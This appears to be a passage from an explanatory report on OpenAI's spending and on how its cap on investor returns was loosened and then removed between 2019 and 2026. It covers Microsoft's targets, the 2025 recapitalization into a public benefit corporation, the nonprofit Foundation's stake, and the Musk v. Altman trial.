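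A better test is whether a competitor has kept up while spending much less. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, which implies costs of about $17.5 billion. OpenAI's costs, calculated the same way and including stock-based pay, were $23.5 billion. The real gap is probably wider, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full, which raises both its revenue and its costs. Even so, both companies spend billions of dollars every month or two. Anthropic has also signed $517 billion of computing deals, according to a report cited in *AI: Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026).

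This is good evidence that OpenAI was not alone in needing billions, but it is weaker than it looks because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, co-wrote *AI and Compute* while at OpenAI. The two companies may be spending so much partly because their leaders learned the same lesson at OpenAI.

Other rivals seem to have managed with far less. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, famously reported a training cost of a few million dollars. Such figures usually cover one final training run, so the right comparison is with the roughly $500 million that OpenAI spent on final runs for several models in 2024. The difference is still large. A laboratory that follows others also saves money because it can learn from their published methods and products and skip many of the experiments that failed.

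A cheap model that arrives later is consistent with Sutskever's 2019 statement that OpenAI could not stay at the cutting edge without far more compute. But it is evidence against OpenAI's stronger claim that building AGI requires billions of dollars. If followers can reach the same abilities cheaply after a delay, much of the money pays for being first rather than for the abilities themselves.

OpenAI didn't need some of its spending even to lead the field. Anthropic largely avoided image and video generation, which takes much more computing power than generating text. OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video app that Smith reported might be costing it millions of dollars a day. It shut Sora down in 2026.

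## How the cap on returns was loosened and then removed, 2019 to 2026

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, first heard about capped profits over dinner with Altman in 2018, when Altman was raising a $500 million round. Scott testified in May 2026 that he found the structure "surprising and interesting", according to GeekWire. OpenAI's first round under the new structure brought in about a fifth of that amount, even though the cap let investors earn up to 100 times their money.

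Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in July 2019, under a cap that OpenAI declined to disclose. The best evidence about that cap and later ones comes from Musk's lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

### Microsoft's sevenfold return

In 2021 Altman said the cap was "single digits now", apparently meaning the multiple on offer to new investors. That fits a January 2023 memo in which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the board to expect $92 billion on a cumulative investment of $13 billion, or about seven times as much. GeekWire reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, confirmed the figures in court but said the return could just as easily have been zero.

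The contract called the $92 billion a "target redemption amount", according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Every investor had such a target, and it worked as a cap because the profits left after OpenAI had paid every investor's target belonged to the nonprofit.

The $92 billion covers several investments, so it gives only an upper limit on the 2019 cap. Even if Microsoft had agreed to get just its money back on the later $12 billion, the first $1 billion could have returned at most $80 billion. The real multiple was probably far lower than 80x.

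OpenAI was therefore right in 2019 to expect lower multiples in later rounds, at least for Microsoft, which at one point had supplied 98% of OpenAI's capital. A Microsoft executive testified that Microsoft's total spending related to OpenAI was "upwards of $100 billion", which could call the sevenfold figure into question. But that total overstates what Microsoft put at risk, because it includes data centers that Microsoft owns and charges OpenAI to use.

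### A cap that grew by 20% a year

Smith noted in a footnote to the memo that Microsoft's target would rise by 20% a year from 2025. The Information and The Economist had reported such a rule in 2023, but OpenAI never announced it. OpenAI published the 100x cap itself, and its chief executive made the single-digit remark, but the $92 billion target and the 20% rule became public through Microsoft's documents and Nadella's testimony.

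The rule loosened the cap a great deal, because an unpaid target of $92 billion that grows 20% a year doubles in less than four years. After ten increases it would be $570 billion, or 44 times Microsoft's investment, and the fifteenth increase, in 2039, would take it past 100 times. These figures leave out a further adjustment for inflation and assume that OpenAI pays nothing in the meantime.

Microsoft had an understandable reason to want the 20% rule, because a fixed cap is worth less to an investor with every year that the company reinvests its profits instead of paying them out. Under the rule, the nonprofit bore most of the cost of delay, since each increase in the cap came out of the profits left for it.

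In May 2023, four months after Smith's memo, Altman told Congress that "profit for investors and employees is capped by binding legal commitments". Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees, quotes this testimony as a promise that should be enforced. The statement was accurate, but the caps were about to start growing at a compound rate, which few listeners would have guessed.

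By then the capped claims were also much larger than in 2019. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as an expert for Musk, said that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI had to make $275 billion to meet every target. Microsoft's share was about a third. The nonprofit's target was $6.08 billion, which was 100 times the $60.8 million valuation of the intellectual property it was based on. First-round investors had the same multiple. The other $177 billion or so belonged to employees and other investors.

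In 2019 OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe. Two orders of magnitude more than $275 billion is $27.5 trillion, close to the yearly output of the United States.

### Why OpenAI wanted ordinary stock

In December 2024, OpenAI publicly argued for ending the capped-profit structure. It wrote that investors wanted to back it but, at the scale of capital it now needed, required "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It proposed becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The PBC would run the business, and the nonprofit would hold shares and fund charitable work. The plan would thus end nonprofit control as well as the caps.

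Investors made the restructuring a condition of roughly $19 billion in equity financing, according to PYMNTS. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI could have lost a $20 billion investment from the Japanese group SoftBank if it missed a deadline at the end of 2025. These terms are strong evidence that OpenAI would have struggled to raise those sums with the caps in place, but weaker evidence that no capped deal was possible, since OpenAI had agreed to the conditions and Microsoft had earlier committed $13 billion under a cap. By 2025, though, investors who disliked caps could buy into a rival instead.

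In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, following talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. It still planned to remove the caps on returns. In a letter to employees, published in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (OpenAI, 2025), Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but did not in a world with many good AGI companies. He added that serving everyone might eventually take trillions of dollars.

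The argument is somewhat persuasive. If one company built AGI and took over much of the economy, a cap would stop its shareholders from owning the proceeds. Altman had said in 2020 that all future value was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". But if several companies build AGI, competition should limit each one's profits, and a cap on just one mostly makes it harder for that company to raise money.

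But if competition really kept profits below the caps, the caps would cost investors nothing, and investors would have little reason to insist on removing them. Some may have objected only to the complexity. *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal* (Levine, 2025) describes the old OpenAI as a company whose investors were each entitled to different cash flows from its future profits. Such a company is hard to value and even harder to list on a stock exchange. Other investors presumably thought OpenAI had a real chance of earning more than the caps allowed. If they were right, the caps still mattered, and removing them took something from the nonprofit.

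The earliest investors probably gained the most. Advisor Perspectives (2025) named Khosla Ventures, the Indian company Infosys and the investor Peter Thiel, and doubted that SoftBank could make 100 times the $30 billion it was investing. SoftBank is a poor comparison because the 100x limit applied only to the first round.

### The October 2025 recapitalization

OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025, when it exchanged the capped profit shares for ordinary stock in a new company, OpenAI Group PBC, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders now own the same type of stock, whose value rises in proportion to the company's.

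| Owner | Share at closing | Value at closing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, plus a warrant | About $130 billion |
| Microsoft | About 27% | About $135 billion |
| Employees, former employees and other investors | 47% | About $235 billion |

The last value is calculated from the $500 billion valuation that the other two imply. According to OpenAI's *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (2025), Microsoft would have held 32.5% without OpenAI's recent funding rounds. On the first day, Microsoft's stake was worth more than ten times the $13 billion it had invested. That was already above the old target of $92 billion, even after raising that target by 20% once.

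The Foundation's warrant is a right to receive more shares later at a set price. It pays out if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the Foundation gets more shares the further the price is above that level. If OpenAI issued no new shares, a tenfold rise would make the company worth $5 trillion. The warrant therefore restores part of the nonprofit's old claim on the returns from extreme success, but outsiders can't tell how large a part because the number of shares is undisclosed (PitchBook, 2026).

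The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, called Class N, that lets it appoint and remove directors. It could sell its entire 26% stake in ordinary stock and still choose the board.

### What the nonprofit gave up and what it gained

Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit would have received very little until OpenAI had met its investors' targets, and then it would have received everything. Now it shares in growth from the first dollar but gets only about a quarter of the largest gains. Schizer's figures can be used to estimate how large the gains would have to be for the old arrangement to give the nonprofit more than the new one.

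The table below gives the nonprofit's share of all the money OpenAI might ever pay its owners. The second column uses the 2023 targets unchanged. The third shows the share if the other owners' targets rise by 20% six times, from 2025 to 2030, and then stay fixed.

| Total paid to all owners | Old terms, 2023 targets | Old terms, after six increases | 26% of ordinary stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | At most $6 billion | At most $6 billion | $26 billion |
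| $275 billion | $6 billion | At most $6 billion | $72 billion |
| $1 trillion | $731 billion | $197 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.7 trillion | $9.2 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

If the targets stay at their 2023 level, the old terms are better for the nonprofit once total payouts pass about $363 billion. After six increases in the targets, that threshold is nearly $1.1 trillion. This rough calculation ignores the warrant, any further dilution of the Foundation's stake, and investors who arrived after 2023, whose claims would have raised the threshold.

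The timing of payouts matters as much as their size. If OpenAI had paid out nothing for 20 years, the 20% rule would have raised the other owners' targets above $10 trillion, and the nonprofit would have received almost nothing even from the payout in the last row. The old terms were worth most to the public if OpenAI became enormously profitable soon, which is roughly what its leaders say they expect.

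Schizer used the same figures to argue that the 2023 agreement had treated the nonprofit badly. It would receive only about 2.2% of the first $275 billion, and he asked whether Microsoft's contribution was really 15 times as important as the nonprofit's. But if the nonprofit's position in 2023 was that poor, swapping it for 26% of the stock was a large improvement unless OpenAI succeeded spectacularly.

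However, OpenAI designed the cap for the case of spectacular success. The nonprofit has now given up most of its claim on the returns in that case, in exchange for a better position if OpenAI's success is more ordinary.

### What the early stakes are worth

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in the funding round that closed at the end of March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). At that valuation, Khosla Ventures' stake is worth more than the old $5 billion limit on returns from its $50 million investment if the firm still owns more than about 0.6% of the company.

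Khosla Ventures started with 5%, so new shares would have had to dilute its stake by 88% to bring it below about 0.6%. Its stake today also depends on the rate at which OpenAI exchanged capped shares for stock. A fair exchange would have given less stock for a claim that was close to its cap. OpenAI has published only the combined stake of employees and investors other than Microsoft, which is 47%.

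The old cap applied only to payouts, so a stake worth more than $5 billion on paper would not have breached it, and OpenAI still has no profits to pay out. A funding round's price is what a few buyers paid for new shares, and early investors could not all sell at that price at once.

Still, the recapitalization made it much easier to turn paper value into cash. The cap had indirectly limited the resale price of a stake, but ordinary shares have no such limit. OpenAI has filed initial paperwork to list its shares on the stock market. Once they are listed, an early investor can collect more than $5 billion by selling shares to other investors, even if OpenAI never distributes any profit.

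The Chronicle of Philanthropy points out that the Foundation's wealth is mostly on paper too. Its stake is now worth close to $200 billion, and in March 2026 the Foundation said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. That is about 0.5% of the stake, whereas US law requires private foundations to spend roughly 5% of their assets each year.

### The critics and the attorneys general

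*Not for Private Gain*, a letter sent to both attorneys general in April 2025, when OpenAI still planned to end nonprofit control, warned that lifting the caps might be "a massive reallocation of wealth from humanity at large" to shareholders. *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, a post by the blogger thezvi, discusses a scenario in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion. Under the old terms, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that and the nonprofit most of it. The post concedes that nobody should base an evaluation on such a projection, though OpenAI itself had encouraged people to think on that scale.

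Critics also object to the price. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, argue that no independent appraiser confirmed that a 26% stake was fair value for what the nonprofit gave up, and that a court or regulator could still order OpenAI to transfer more stock. They belong to a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring. OpenAI says independent financial advisers advised the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously. Both statements can be true, since advising a board is different from publishing an appraisal. Without the advisers' figures, outsiders can't tell how they valued the chance of enormous profits, which was most of what the nonprofit was selling.

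OpenAI answers that the nonprofit is richer and has money it can use sooner. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, wrote that it now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" (Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*). He announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. The timing is a serious point in OpenAI's favor, because money that arrives only after AGI has made investors rich cannot pay for preparing for AGI.

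The attorneys general concentrated on control of the company. Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection after a review of more than a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and California's Rob Bonta signed an agreement with OpenAI. Together they obtained 20 concessions, none of which limits what investors can earn. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of a model.

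The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman, a longtime critic of the restructuring, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, has since provided some evidence, testifying in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and that nobody resisted. But every voting director of the company also sits on the nonprofit's board, so the directors are largely supervising themselves.

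Not for Private Gain (2026), a follow-up to the letter, still calls the restructuring "a major loss for the public". It now gives more attention to safety oversight than to the caps, and it counts the Foundation's stake as a real benefit because the Foundation can start spending earlier. It also describes the caps as a limit on investors' influence if OpenAI becomes exceptionally powerful. The loss of that limit would remain even if the Foundation had received a fair price in dollars.

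### The cap in Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit could have produced a ruling on whether OpenAI was free to loosen the cap. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for private gain, but he did not object to every capped-profit structure, testifying that it "depends on how high the cap is". By that standard, Microsoft's 7x cap was far lower than the 100x cap of 2019, at least until the annual increases began.

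The two sides also disputed whether the 2023 Microsoft deal had ended the caps. On paper it had not, since each investor had a target and the nonprofit was entitled to the remainder. Musk's side could fairly argue that a limit growing by 20% a year might never take effect. The date of any breach mattered because Musk sued in 2024 and the law gave him three years to do so. A breach in 2023 would have been recent enough, but one in 2019 would not.

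On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported it, according to Michigan Public (2026). She dismissed the claims as untimely, so neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had broken its obligations as a charity.

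Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California (The Decoder, 2026). There was no news of a ruling by early December 2026. California's attorney general may return to the subject before the court rules. Aguilar and Bracy report that his office has confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI, but they do not say whether it concerns the price the nonprofit accepted.
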